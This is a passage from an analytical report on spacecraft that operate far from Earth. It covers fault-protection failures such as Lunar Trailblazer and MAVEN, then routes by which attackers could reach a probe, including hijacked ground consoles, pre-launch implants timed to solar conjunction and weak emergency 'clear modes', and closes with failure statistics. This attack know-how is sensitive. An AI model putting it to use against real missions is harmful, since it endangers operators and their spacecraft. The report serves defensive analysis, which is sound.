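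CAPSTONE was nearly lost this way in July 2022, half a year before its command-loss timer had to rescue it. NASA found that operators investigating odd readings had sent a badly formatted command that disabled the radio. Fault protection should have restarted the radio at once, but a flaw in the flight software prevented it. According to Futurism's *Hard not to root for the little guy*, the spacecraft's autonomous software kept the antenna pointed at Earth and the battery charged, and later cleared the problem.

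One remedy is to keep emergency settings in memory that survives a restart and that routine commands do not change. After a bad command, a restart restores the good settings. But if the stored settings are wrong, every restart brings back the error, as happened to Lunar Trailblazer.

### When fault protection does the damage

Lunar Trailblazer was a small, $72 million NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon. After its launch, operators made contact with it at 5:13 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February 2025 and lost contact at about 4:30 the next morning, according to NASA. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) made public a NASA review board's finding, obtained through a freedom-of-information request, that software had pointed the solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun.

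NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the mission's loss to the pointing error combined with "many erroneous on-board fault management actions". The board judged that the team could have recovered from any one of the problems given enough time. It accepted five root causes identified by Lockheed Martin, the builder, and added the radio as a sixth.

| Flaw | Effect in flight |
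|---|---|
| Sign error in a stored value that safe mode used to aim the panels | Panels turned away from the Sun |
| Voltage limit set too low | Four false alarms, each with an automatic response |
| Conflict between panel commands, safe mode and the voltage response | Restart of the main computer |
| Unsuitable response to errors between the computer and the power unit | Spontaneous power resets |
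| Fault management that restarted the computer too readily | Restarts reached their permitted limit |
| Wrong radio settings after a reset | No commands in, no data out |

The operators found that the panels faced the wrong way and turned them back, but they did not change the value in permanent memory. A false voltage alarm could then lead to a reset, and each reset turned the panels away from the Sun again. The battery drained while the team was dealing with the resets.

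The team could detect the probe's carrier signal for four hours. They had prepared commands to turn the panels to the Sun and files to correct both safe mode and the voltage limit, but the radio had started with the wrong settings and accepted neither. After its third reset the radio started correctly, but it lost power within five minutes. A signal took little more than a second to reach the probe, so distance contributed almost nothing to the gap in contact.

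Engineers had come close to catching several of these flaws on the ground. A test of the panel motors showed the two panels turning in opposite directions, and somebody closed the query with a note that the software would account for it. Lockheed Martin never used the flight software to test the panels from command to final position. A power specialist had worked out the correct voltage limit, but it was never added to the flight software. The project team had seen unexplained power resets and chose to handle them with fault protection without knowing their cause, which the review board calls poor practice.

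On the ground, few experts were present at 4:30 in the morning, nobody was clearly in charge of the emergency, and some team members worked shifts of more than 24 hours. To save money, the project had cut some of the data that the spacecraft reported about itself, including a count of the commands it had received. It had also encrypted the command link to keep out intruders, and the operators did not fully understand how the probe authenticated commands in safe mode. Both changes made recovery harder because the operators could not be sure which of their commands had arrived.

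The design of Janus, a pair of asteroid probes that NASA cancelled before launch, contained the same mistake about the direction of the panels' axes. If NASA had flown all three spacecraft with that design, this one mistake could have turned the panels of each away from the Sun, a common-mode failure.

In the autumn of 2026, a much simpler fault-protection error ended another mission. Otter 24C, a satellite built by the American company Starfish Space to inspect dead satellites and rocket bodies in orbit, launched on 1 October. The company made contact but lost it while checking the spacecraft's systems. *Addio al satellite Otter* (MeteoWeb, 2026) reports that Starfish and NASA concluded the fault-protection software was wrongly keeping the radio off. The satellite may otherwise be healthy, but nobody can send it the command to turn the radio on. *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter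 spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (Boyle, 2026) puts the value of the NASA mission at $15 million.

Software may need to turn off a radio that draws too much current or overheats, but letting it keep the radio off indefinitely is dangerous. The usual safeguard is a command-loss timer, which fails if a faulty rule switches the radio off again after each restart.

### When safe mode never starts

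Proba-3 is a pair of European Space Agency (ESA) satellites that fly 150 metres apart. One blocks the Sun's disk so that the other, the Coronagraph, can photograph the Sun's faint outer atmosphere. On the weekend of 14 February 2026, the Coronagraph began to lose its orientation. *Will Proba-3 phone home?* (Dinner, 2026) cites ESA's explanation that a chain reaction had kept the satellite from entering safe mode. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, the battery drained quickly, and the satellite went silent.

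ESA considered steering the companion satellite closer to inspect the silent one, an option few operators have. On 19 March it announced that a ground station in Spain had received data from the Coronagraph after a month of silence. Wall (2026) reports in *'A great relief!' Europe's Proba-3 solar-eclipse satellite phones home* that its solar panel was facing the Sun again and charging the battery. ESA let the electronics warm up before trying anything major.

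Engineers then checked the subsystems one by one. They traced the chain reaction to an operation the satellite had carried out in February, and they patched the root cause in its software. The satellite later repeated the operation safely, and the pair resumed formation flying, according to ESA's *We're back*. ESA does not describe the flaw.

The Coronagraph and Lunar Trailblazer both ran out of power after their panels turned away from the Sun. The Coronagraph later received sunlight again, and its electronics survived a month of cold. NASA listened for Lunar Trailblazer until July 2025 and heard nothing. Survival after a complete loss of power depends partly on how the spacecraft happens to drift, but designers can improve the odds by making it restart on its own when its panels produce current again.

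On 6 December 2025, MAVEN, a $582 million NASA orbiter that had studied Mars since 2014, passed behind the planet while working normally and did not resume contact on the other side. *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (CBS News, 2026) describes how controllers blindly sent commands to restart its computer. A fragment of data that engineers later found in recordings from a radio experiment showed that MAVEN was spinning at 2.7 turns a minute. *NASA ends MAVEN Mars orbiter mission after December communication failure* (Shah, 2026) reports that the spin deprived MAVEN of solar power and drained its batteries over several hours.

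MAVEN's routine silence behind Mars lasted less than half an hour, but it hid the start of the problem and most of the evidence. Live Science's *'In an unrecoverable state'* (2026) reports that the root cause was still unknown when NASA ended the mission in June 2026. The fragment of data shows how MAVEN lost power but not why it began to spin. Fault protection may have failed to respond, responded wrongly, or faced a fault that nothing on board could correct.

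### Silence that begins on Earth

A healthy spacecraft can seem lost because of a mistake on the ground. After NASA's two ESCAPADE probes launched to Mars in November 2025, the team expected a signal within one to three hours. Six hours passed before they noticed that the ground antennas were pointing in slightly the wrong direction. Robert Lillis, the mission's leader, told NPR that he had immediately thought of Lunar Trailblazer.

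A damaged antenna can reduce contact with many missions for months. DSS-14, the 70-metre antenna at Goldstone in California, is one of the three largest in the Deep Space Network. In September 2025 it turned too far, which strained cables and pipes at its centre and caused flooding from its fire-suppression system. *NASA Concludes Antenna Mishap Investigation, Releases Report* (Russell, 2026) announced the results of the investigation on 5 June 2026. The investigation board attributed the accident mainly to software weaknesses, human error and an undetected failure in the antenna's hydraulic limit system. Lunar Trailblazer also had a protective system whose fault went unnoticed until the system was needed.

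Operators can often combine smaller antennas to replace a large one, but this leaves the smaller antennas less time for other spacecraft. The most distant probes have fewer alternatives. Canberra's 70-metre antenna is the only one that can send commands to Voyager 2, because the probe is too far south for the other sites. NASA took the antenna out of service for an upgrade in March 2020, and Voyager 2 received no routine commands for most of that year. If the wrong command of 2023 had coincided with such an outage, the team would have had to rely on the automatic reset in October.

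### Does more autonomy lower the risk?

Pujari and colleagues suggest that long recoveries may justify more autonomy, so that a spacecraft can diagnose some faults itself and send its operators better information. The speed of the recent losses supports this suggestion. MAVEN's batteries lasted several hours, but operators need 56 hours on average to bring a spacecraft out of safe mode, so they cannot rescue one that loses power within hours.

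The losses of Lunar Trailblazer and Otter 24C are evidence against automatic action on a false premise, but only weak evidence against software that diagnoses faults and chooses remedies. Automatic responses helped destroy one mission and ended the other, but neither case involved sophisticated autonomy. Lunar Trailblazer's software compared a voltage with a wrong limit and carried out a fixed response, four times. Otter 24C had advanced software for steering itself around other objects with little help from the ground, but NASA (2026) had planned to begin those approaches in early 2027, and a much more basic function turned off the radio before then. Entering safe mode belongs to Level 0, the lowest level on the scale that Baker and Phillips propose.

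Better diagnosis might even have helped Lunar Trailblazer, because a program that compared the excess-voltage alarm with the falling battery charge could have detected that they were inconsistent. But the program would also have needed testing, and the project ran out of time to test what it already had. The review board criticises the design for giving two separate parts of the software authority over safe mode. Another layer of decision-making could have caused more conflicts of the same kind.

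Counting dramatic cases also gives a biased picture of fault protection, because review boards investigate losses, while a successful switch to a backup may get one line in a weekly status report. The 21 spacecraft Imken studied entered safe mode 240 times, and some kept working for more than a decade. This is good evidence that basic fault protection saves missions, but it does not show that adding further protection would save more of them.

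Extra fault-handling software is worth more when the contact gap is longer. The imaginary probe in the earlier worked example has one fault a year and fails to handle 5 percent of its faults. Each unhandled fault takes ten days on average to become final. Suppose extra software would reduce the 5 percent to 3 percent, but might sometimes act wrongly and destroy the probe at once. With a contact gap of 30 days, the software prevents 0.019 losses a year, so it is worth having if it destroys a probe less than once in about 53 years. With a gap of one day, operators would catch most of those faults in time anyway. The software then prevents only 0.0019 losses a year, so it is worth having only if it destroys a probe less than once in about 530 years.

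The timing of the losses supports the same conclusion. Lunar Trailblazer failed within a day of launch and Otter 24C within about a month, both before their operators had finished checking them out. New software is least proven in that period, but the spacecraft is also close to Earth and operators can arrange frequent contact. Operators could restrict hard-to-reverse automatic responses until they have seen the system work, then allow more of them as the contact gap grows. This would have helped Lunar Trailblazer only if the right people had been watching. The review board believes a power specialist who looked at the battery's charge before the signal disappeared would have seen that something was seriously wrong.

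## How can an attacker reach a machine that its owner cannot?

Distance hinders attackers as well as owners, but only on some routes. An attacker who transmits from Earth has to cover the same distance as the owner. One who breaks into the control centre can use the owner's antennas. One who tampered with the machine before launch, or who sends another machine alongside it, may not need a link from Earth. Castanon Remy and Xu (2025), in *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures*, distinguish an attack's entry point, where the attacker gets in, from its impact point, where the effect appears. For a distant probe, the two can be hundreds of millions of kilometres apart.

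### Commanding a probe by radio

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. A probe 225 million kilometres from a transmitter, roughly the average distance of Mars, is 225,000 times as far away as a satellite at 1,000 kilometres. It therefore receives 225,000², or about 5 × 10¹⁰, times less power from the same transmitter. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio), the loss is 107.

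Owners can compensate for the loss by using better equipment and sending commands more slowly. The table shows one way, with invented but realistic figures. Its four factors multiply to about 5 × 10¹⁰.

| Change from the satellite's link to the probe's | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Transmitter of 20 kilowatts instead of 100 watts | 200 times |
| Ground dish 70 metres wide instead of 3 | 544 times |
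| A 3-metre dish on the probe instead of a broad-beam antenna | about 30,000 times |
| Slower commands | about 15 times |

The probe's dish and the slow commands help an outsider as much as the owner. The transmitter and the ground dish help only whoever controls them, and without them an outsider using the small station sends a signal about 109,000 times too weak. He could make up part of the difference by sending even more slowly, but a receiver accepts only certain rates. To command the probe as its owner does, he needs to use the owner's station or one much like it.

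The probe cannot identify a sender from the signal's direction. From 225 million kilometres away, Earth is about 0.003 degrees across, while the beam of a 3-metre dish on the probe is about one degree wide, so every station on the side of Earth facing the probe is inside the beam. An outsider with a large dish could also transmit while the owner's antennas are serving other spacecraft, and the owner might see no sign of it until the next session.

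Few organisations have such dishes. The space agencies of Europe, China, Russia and India all operate deep-space antennas at least 32 metres wide, so the direct route is open mainly to states, and to anyone who gets permission to use a large dish. In 2014 a private group, with NASA's agreement, used the 305-metre radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico to command ISEE-3, a probe launched in 1978. NASA had long since removed its own equipment for talking to the probe. The group worked out the commands from old documents, so the obscure command format had given the probe little protection.

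The barrier also changes during a mission. Mars is more than seven times as far from Earth at its farthest as at its nearest, so a probe there receives about 53 times as much power from the same station at the closest approach. Just after launch there is hardly any barrier. A probe leaving Earth at 3 kilometres a second takes about a week to travel 2 million kilometres, where it still receives more than 10,000 times as much power as it will at 225 million. Some probes also return close to Earth, as BepiColombo did in 2020 when it passed within 13,000 kilometres to change its course towards Mercury.

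A distant probe in safe mode is usually harder for both its owner and an intruder to reach, because it listens through its broad-beam antenna and so loses the factor of 30,000 in the table. The owner may then need the strongest transmitter available and the lowest command rate, and an outsider with a weaker station has even less chance of reaching it.

### Using the owner's antennas

An intruder in the ground segment does not need a transmitter, because the owner's dish sends his commands with the same power as the owner's. He needs access to the network, a stolen password or a software flaw, and enough knowledge of the spacecraft to compose a command it will carry out. Castanon Remy, Ear and colleagues, in *SoK*, reviewed 87 publications on space system security and concluded that the most effective way to attack a spacecraft is through the ground segment. Their sources are academic papers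 from 2013 to 2023, so this is evidence of what researchers have found feasible, not of what attackers do most often.

Distance slows an attack by this route but does not weaken it. The intruder has to wait for a session with the probe, and then for the signal to travel. If the probe is at Mars, he would see the result of a command 6 to 44 minutes after sending it, so he would have to send a prepared sequence, as the owner does, rather than steer the probe moment by moment. Staff are more likely to be watching during a session than between sessions, but they have little reason to suspect a command that comes from their own system.

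Encrypting the radio link does not protect against an intruder who gets in before the point of encryption, because the ground system will encrypt the intruder's commands along with the legitimate ones. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) therefore covers the whole "command stack", the chain from the operations centre to execution on the spacecraft. Missions may encrypt each part of the chain differently.

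A flaw disclosed in August 2026 shows how easily somebody can leave one of these legs unprotected. The AMMOS Instrument Toolkit is open-source software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for building ground systems, and AIT-GUI is its control console, which operators use in a web browser. *When the NASA Ground Station Has No Lock on the Door*, by Cycode, the security company that found the flaw, explains that the console accepted commands without a login. The console also ignored a setting that should have let only the operator's own computer connect, so other computers on the network could reach it. A firewall did not fully solve the problem, because a malicious website opened by an operator could make the operator's browser send commands to the console.

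The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 2.5.2 on 12 August and published a security advisory the next day, according to it-daily's *NASA Software AIT-GUI Allowed Spacecraft Commands Without any Login*. Fadelli (2026) reports in *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands* that NASA said its engineers had confirmed and resolved the problem. Nobody had publicly reported an attack or an affected mission when she updated the article on 21 August. Cycode still advises anyone whose console was exposed to review the command history, since a forged command would have looked like an operator's.

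OSV's *CVE-2026-60112* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an earlier fault in the console that gave any visitor on the network a valid session without checking credentials. That fault affected versions before 2.5.1, and version 2.5.1 still had the flaw Cycode found. A related entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-60113*, concerns the toolkit's interface to the Deep Space Network, where an intruder without a password could start or stop communication sessions and insert data into active links. A spacecraft that authenticates its commands should still reject forged data inserted after the owner's encryption. However, stopping sessions would lengthen the contact gap without requiring any command to the spacecraft.

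None of these mistakes is unique to space. *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes a scenario in which missing security protocols and wrong configuration let an intruder into the network. Cycode's researcher found the console's flaw with the help of AI that reads source code. The whole flaw was visible in code that anyone could download, and attackers can use the same kind of tool. But owners can install a fix for ground software as soon as it exists, without waiting for a session as they must with a probe.

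### An implant planted before launch

An attacker who compromises the supply chain does not need a radio signal strong enough to reach the machine, because the malicious code or circuit travels with it. The attacker needs access to a supplier, a software library or the assembly site, and must know the design well enough to make the implant work years later and keep it from showing up in tests. Tampering with the data used to train an onboard AI system is a related method.

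A ground test will miss an implant triggered by a date, a position or a manoeuvre unless the test reproduces that trigger. For example, if an implant is set to act in the sixth year of a mission, a test will miss it unless the onboard clock is run past the fifth year.

Long silences then help the attacker. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and agencies stop sending commands to their Mars spacecraft for about two weeks. Astronomers can calculate these dates centuries ahead, so an attacker can program them into an implant before launch. If damage takes ten days on average to become final, as in the earlier examples, an implant that acts at the start of a two-week silence has a 75 percent chance of destroying the spacecraft before its owner can send a command.

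Nobody can recover a distant probe and examine its circuits for an implant, so its owners would have trouble telling a well-made implant from a fault. No implant in a deep-space probe is publicly known.

Unless the attacker can also send commands to the implant, he cannot adapt it to a change of plan or call it off when his government's relations with the owner improve. An implant that waits for a signal from Earth requires a strong enough transmitter or access to the owner's, so it has the same limits as the other routes. Implants therefore suit sabotage better than theft or continuing control.

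Spacecraft have had weak defences against malicious code already on board. Bailey writes in *Mitigating Cyber Threats for Space Systems using Defense in Depth* that security for space systems has traditionally concentrated on the ground segment. If the spacecraft had any protection, it was typically only encryption and authentication of the link. Both apply to messages from outside, so neither stops an implant that generates commands within the onboard computer.

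### A neighbouring machine

A spacecraft close to a probe can reach it with a much stronger radio signal than a distant transmitter can. A one-watt transmitter without a dish, 100 kilometres from the probe, would deliver more than ten times as much power to it as a 20-kilowatt transmitter on a 70-metre dish 225 million kilometres away. The nearby spacecraft must still be where the probe's antenna can receive its signal, and the probe must still accept its commands.

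Reaching the machine is the hard part of an attack. Castanon Remy and Xu describe an attack in which one spacecraft grabs another and forces it into a collision. The attacker needs a ground network to track the target, a manoeuvrable spacecraft and a way to launch it. They cite a reported demonstration in 2022, when a Chinese satellite towed a dead satellite to a graveyard orbit, where operators leave disused satellites. The demonstration showed the capability but was not an attack, because the dead satellite was also China's.

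Around Earth, an attacker might instead take over a satellite that is already near the target. Castanon Remy and Xu note that he could steer it into a collision if it had propulsion, though the only publicly recorded collisions between satellites were unintentional. In its list of attack techniques, ESA adds that hijacked satellites could jam radio signals together. It considers the danger greater in a large constellation, where an intruder might take over many satellites at once.

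Far from Earth, an attacker has few machines near the target to take over. To send a new one, the attacker has to wait for a suitable launch date, which comes about every 26 months for Mars, and the journey then takes months. Other governments would notice the launch, though they might not be able to track a small craft once it arrived. Only states with planetary programmes could attack this way, and they would have to value the target highly.

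Machines that work together are an exception, because their owners have already placed one near another. Rovers on Mars send most of their data home through orbiters and can also receive commands through them. An intruder who controlled an orbiter could withhold or alter that traffic, unless the rover and its control centre authenticate messages from end to end. Docking could connect machines more closely, and commercial servicing vehicles have docked with satellites since 2020. If a servicing vehicle and its client share only a mechanical grip, an intruder who controls one can push or turn the other. If they also share a data cable, the client's security depends on which data and commands it accepts through the cable.

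### What authorised tests found

Spacecraft owners have let security researchers attack real spacecraft, or software from them, under controlled conditions. NASA has experimented on its own spacecraft at the end of their missions and found that those without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable to interference with their commands. The NASA standard that reports these experiments does not identify the spacecraft or describe what happened to them.

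In April 2023, ESA let a team from the French company Thales attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite in low orbit that ESA had built to test new control software. The team started with the ordinary access rights of an outside experimenter, used weaknesses in the software to gain more control, and then introduced malicious code. The code let them alter images from the satellite's camera, for instance by masking chosen areas of the ground, and hide their activity. ESA could restore normal operation throughout the test.

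The exercise showed that an intruder could falsify a satellite's data without disabling it, and that the owner might not notice for a long time. It did not show that an outsider could get in by radio, because ESA had given the team initial access. OPS-SAT was also unusually open because it was designed to run outside experimenters' software.

The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, built a small satellite called Moonlighter as a target for hackers in Hack-A-Sat, a US military contest. The satellite went into orbit in the summer of 2023, and five teams competed that August at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The Italian team mHACKeroni won. The contest gave researchers practice with the short contact periods and limited data rates of a real orbit, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The builders had isolated the contest computer from the systems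 that kept the satellite working. This protected Moonlighter from careless competitors, but it meant the contest could not show how easily an intruder would destroy an ordinary satellite.

The broadest evidence about onboard software from that year came from Johannes Willbold of Ruhr University Bochum and colleagues. They examined the firmware, or built-in software, of three small satellites: the Estonian ESTCube-1, the German Flying Laptop and OPS-SAT. They found serious vulnerabilities in all three, and often poor control over who could send commands. They also surveyed 19 professional satellite developers. Three satellites are a small sample, and university and experimental missions tend to have small budgets, so the result is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in large commercial or military satellites. ESTCube-1's mission had ended in 2015, so an attack could no longer disrupt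 its work, but that is no reason to think its flaws were unusual.

Drawing on that study, Bader (2024), who works for the manufacturer Airbus, writes in *On Requirements & Concepts for TT&C Link Key Management* that many satellites in operation have no cryptographic protection on their command links. He says that owners relied on obscurity and on the belief that an attacker could not get access to the radio link. That belief is wrong in low orbit but closer to the truth for a probe at Mars, because of the 107-decibel loss.

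European agencies and companies have since agreed on more systematic checks. Their standard on security in space systems (ECSS, 2024) covers software vulnerability analysis, security audits and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. A satellite built before the standard may fly for another decade, and its owner can apply only fixes that can be sent by radio.

### Locks that can shut out the owner

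Encryption hides a command's content, while authentication shows that the command came from someone who holds the right secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a code from the command and attaches it. The spacecraft then repeats the calculation and checks that the two codes match. An outsider with a large dish can reach the receiver, but without the key should not be able to make the spacecraft execute a command.

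The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on technical standards, has a protocol for protecting these links. The *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) lets each mission choose which protections to use. A separate standard, the Extended Procedures, covers key management.

An owner who loses the keys, or whose spacecraft loses them, is locked out just as an outsider is. Radiation can corrupt the spacecraft's copy, and a fire or a mistake can destroy the copy on Earth. Bader points out that memory degrades in space, so a spacecraft should carry several sets of keys and its operators should check a set before switching to it. Each spare set makes a lockout less likely, but operators must also keep it secret on the ground for the whole mission.

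The spacecraft must also be able to read the first message of a contact. Bader makes this a firm requirement, because in an emergency there may be no time to set up a secure connection first. Internet protocols usually begin with an exchange of messages to agree on a key. At Mars, one exchange takes between 6 and 44 minutes, and a probe with a damaged transmitter could not reply. Owners therefore load the first keys before launch.

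A numbering mistake can lock out commands even when both sides have the right key. Each protected message has a number that must be higher than the last one, so that nobody can record a command and resend it. In an example from NASA Goddard's *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication* (2026), operators send commands 1 to 10, followed by an urgent command numbered 11. Command 6 gets lost, so the spacecraft discards 7 to 10, accepts the urgent command and requests 6 to 10 again. If they arrive with their old numbers, the spacecraft rejects all five as out of date. Numbering messages only after the ground software has decided what to resend prevents this.

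Protection makes messages longer, too. In the standard's calculation, the shortest command is 18 bytes long without protection, and the planners allow 64 bytes with security and error correction. At 8 bits a second, a plausible rate for a distant probe in an emergency, the unprotected command takes 18 seconds to send and the protected one takes 64. The extra time matters most when the probe is tumbling and its antenna faces Earth for only part of each turn.

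Authentication also improves reliability, because it rejects commands that noise has damaged. The standard notes that it detects such errors better than the older error-checking code that missions near Earth use. The standard also recommends that the spacecraft correct transmission errors before it checks authenticity. If correction succeeds but authentication fails, somebody may be trying to break in. This can also be a false alarm, because error correction occasionally misses an error, which authentication then reports as a security failure.

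Operators also need to understand the protection they add. If Lunar Trailblazer's team had practised recovery with authentication switched on, they might have avoided their confusion about it in safe mode, without making the probe easier to hijack.

### When somebody steals the keys

An attacker can also obtain the owner's keys. Bader estimates that more than 20 years can pass between a satellite's design and the end of its mission, and argues that owners have to expect an attack on the ground segment in that time. Under the CCSDS Extended Procedures, operators encrypt new working keys with master keys loaded before launch, then send them to the spacecraft. An attacker who has copied the master keys can decrypt the new working keys as they are sent, so changing the working keys does not keep him out.

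Bader sees promise in a method from messaging apps, in which the two sides keep creating new keys from fresh secrets that they never send in readable form. A thief who only listens loses access once the keys change, even if he overhears the whole exchange. The method fails if he interferes, for instance by taking over the spacecraft and preventing the change. Bader thinks it reasonable to assume that the thief will be passive for a while, since nobody can contact a satellite whenever they like.

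The control centre and the probe must use the same keys, and a long contact gap makes a mismatch harder to fix. If a message is lost halfway through a change of keys, the two may end up using different ones, and the centre may not find out for hours or days. Keeping the old keys valid until the probe confirms the new ones would prevent a lockout, but any stolen copies would also stay valid until then.

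Security software can also give attackers a way in. *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* describes a flaw in the authentication part of software that protects communication between spacecraft and the ground. AISLE, the security company that found the flaw with AI, claimed that it could have put many missions at risk, including NASA's Mars rovers. An attacker would first have needed something like an operator's stolen user name and password, so the flaw would mainly have helped someone who had already got past one defence.

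### Emergency modes that accept plain commands

Some designers give a spacecraft a "clear mode", in which it accepts commands that lack encryption, authentication or both. This mode lets the owner command the spacecraft even if the keys are lost or the security equipment breaks, but it also lets anyone else with a strong enough transmitter do so.

Who can use clear mode depends on what switches it on. If only an encrypted command can do so, nobody without the key can switch it on, including an owner who has lost the key. If the spacecraft switches by itself in an emergency, the owner gets help when it is most needed, but an outsider who caused an emergency, or waited for one, could also send commands without the key. A command-loss timer that ends in clear mode would have this weakness, because it would run out whether the receiver had broken or an outsider was jamming the owner's commands.

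According to NASA's Goddard standard, the agency "frowns on" using clear mode in flight, where a spacecraft accepts commands with neither encryption nor authentication. The standard permits this only under an emergency waiver, with a written acceptance of the risk and a plan for returning to normal. Several missions without a clear mode use a default key instead, which operators keep in reserve. The spacecraft switches to this key in an emergency, and operators return it to an ordinary key once it has recovered.

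A default key lets the team regain access if the working key is corrupted or forgotten, and it still keeps out strangers. It does not help if the decryption equipment has failed. It also has to stay secret and available for the whole mission, although the team may never need it. The designs of such emergency features are also worth protecting. The Aerospace Corporation includes descriptions of ways to disable or bypass link protection among the sensitive information that a mission should guard.

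### NASA's exception for deep space

NASA's protection standard requires missions to encrypt the command stack and to use at least authentication on any backup to an encrypted link. However, missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth may limit the controls on the radio link if the threat to the link is low and the controls would be a significant burden on operations or on the mission's success.

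The standard does not explain why it draws the line there, but one possible reason is that radio power falls with distance. A receiver 2 million kilometres away gets one four-millionth of the power it would get at 1,000 kilometres. Protection also becomes more burdensome with distance, because command rates fall and each failed attempt takes longer to discover. Telescopes and solar observatories about 1.5 million kilometres away are too close to qualify for the exception.

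The imaginary probe from the earlier worked example suffers 0.01 successful and final attacks a year. If all of them come by direct radio and authentication would stop nine in ten, it prevents 0.009 such attacks a year. Authentication is then worth having if it permanently locks the owner out less than once in about 111 years. If distance makes these attacks a hundred times rarer, permanent lockouts must occur less than once in about 11,000 years. By the rule of three, an owner would need some 33,000 machine-years without a lockout to be 95 percent sure of that.

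This supports the exception for a probe that only one or two hostile states could reach, if they have no reason to try. The argument is weaker for a mission lasting decades, because the link hardware stays the same while other countries build larger antennas and political relations change. The calculation also leaves out the week after launch, any return past Earth, and the harm a hijacked probe could do to others. A mission could use full protection near Earth and relax it further out, as long as the change does not create another way to lock out the owner.

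The exception applies only to the space link, so a deep-space mission still has to protect the rest of the command stack. This makes sense because an intruder in the control centre can use the owner's transmitter however far away the machine is. NASA also requires its teams to report unexplained interference and to train for it, since operators can easily miss signs of an intrusion if they aren't looking for them. NASA lists the standard as mandatory, with some provision for older projects.

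### Updates repair faults and open a route in

Software updates from Earth can repair faults such as the one that cut off contact with the Proba-3 Coronagraph. But an intruder who can send an update gains more than one who can send only a single command, because his changes may survive a restart. He could also alter the software that checks later updates to stop the owner from removing his changes.

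Making software unchangeable closes this route but also makes its mistakes permanent, such as the test routine that contributed to the loss of Phobos 1. Security equipment has the same problem. Bader explains that manufacturers often build the cryptography into a chip. Some chips cannot be altered after manufacture, and changing the others in orbit is risky because a failed update can be hard to reverse. Designers therefore have to choose methods that will still be secure at the end of the mission, including against quantum computers, which may break some of today's codes.

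A common compromise is to keep a small, simple program in permanent memory and allow updates to everything else. The permanent program can receive commands, check that an update carries a valid digital signature, and restore an earlier version of the software. A signature does not protect against an intruder who has stolen the signing key or an owner who signs a faulty update, as Viking 1's controllers in effect did with their battery software.

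A trial period protects against some of those mistakes. The spacecraft runs the new software for a set time and returns to the old version unless operators confirm the change. The period has to be longer than the gap between contacts, or the spacecraft will undo good updates before anyone can approve them. On a probe with a weekly command session, a bad update could therefore run for at least a week, and one that turns the solar panels away from the Sun may do damage within a few hours.

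## What do the records of spacecraft failures and cyberattacks show?

Researchers have demonstrated that outsiders can break into satellites, but finding out how often this happens, and whether it destroys more spacecraft than faults do, requires records of real losses and attacks. Reliability engineers and insurers record losses, while security researchers record attacks. These records are hard to compare because they count different kinds of events.

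### How many satellites fail

Failure rates depend heavily on which satellites an analyst includes and what counts as a failure. *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates* (Jacklin, 2019) found that 41.3 percent of small-satellite missions launched from 2000 to 2016 failed at least partly. Launch failures destroyed 6.1 percent, 24.2 percent failed completely in orbit, and 11 percent achieved only some of their goals. *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers* (Norris, Bettinger and Grile, 2025) found that about 16 of 809 satellites launched since 1965 failed, or 1.98 percent, most of them because they could not transmit.

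Many of the satellites in Jacklin's sample were one-off designs built by universities, often without radiation-resistant electronics. If he found no paper or news report about a mission after its launch, he presumed that it had failed. His list of complete failures therefore includes the University of Tokyo's XI-IV, which sent back photographs of Earth for years after its launch in 2003. He may also have counted some failures as successes, because universities tend to call a dead satellite a success if it taught the students who built it.

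His headline figures average the yearly percentages, so 2004, with six satellites in the sample, counts as much as 2013, with 88. Across all 522 satellites in his yearly table, 29 percent failed completely and 9 percent failed partially. He left out another 270, mostly from commercial and military series of identical satellites, because their owners rarely report failures.

Analysts also have to account for satellites that are still working when a study ends. *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability* (Castet and Saleh, 2009) used the Kaplan-Meier estimator to do this for 1,584 satellites launched between January 1990 and October 2008. Suppose that four of 100 satellites fail in their first year, and that 46 others have been observed for only one year when the study ends. Of the 50 that enter a second year, two fail. Dividing the six failures by 100 satellites suggests that 94 percent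 survive two years. The estimator multiplies the survival rate in the first year (96 of 100) by the rate in the second (48 of 50), which gives 92 percent. This method requires a launch date and a last known working date for every satellite, including those that haven't failed.

Their sample ends before the boom in small satellites and large constellations. Studies of later launches disagree about the trend. Grile and Bettinger (2023), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020*, found that reliability had generally risen over the 30 years. Grile, Bettinger and Schubert Kabban (2025), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020*, found that satellites launched from 2011 to 2020 were the least reliable of the three decades. They link this to many early or failed re-entries into the atmosphere. A study that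 did not count early re-entries as failures could reach a different conclusion about that decade.

Deep-space probes resemble machines out of contact more closely, but there are far fewer of them. Grile and Bettinger (2024), in *Reliability analysis of deep space satellites launched 1991–2020*, name crashes, propulsion failures and telemetry failures as the main causes of loss. Probes also fail disproportionately early, a pattern engineers call infant mortality. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles*, which covers 1958 to 2022, reports the same pattern overall, though some groups of probes failed mainly from wear. American missions were generally the most reliable.

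Early failures often happen near Earth and most crashes happen at the destination, so the danger from faults is concentrated at the start and end of a mission. A probe's average failure rate can look misleadingly low because it includes the years of uneventful cruising in between.

### What breaks, and why

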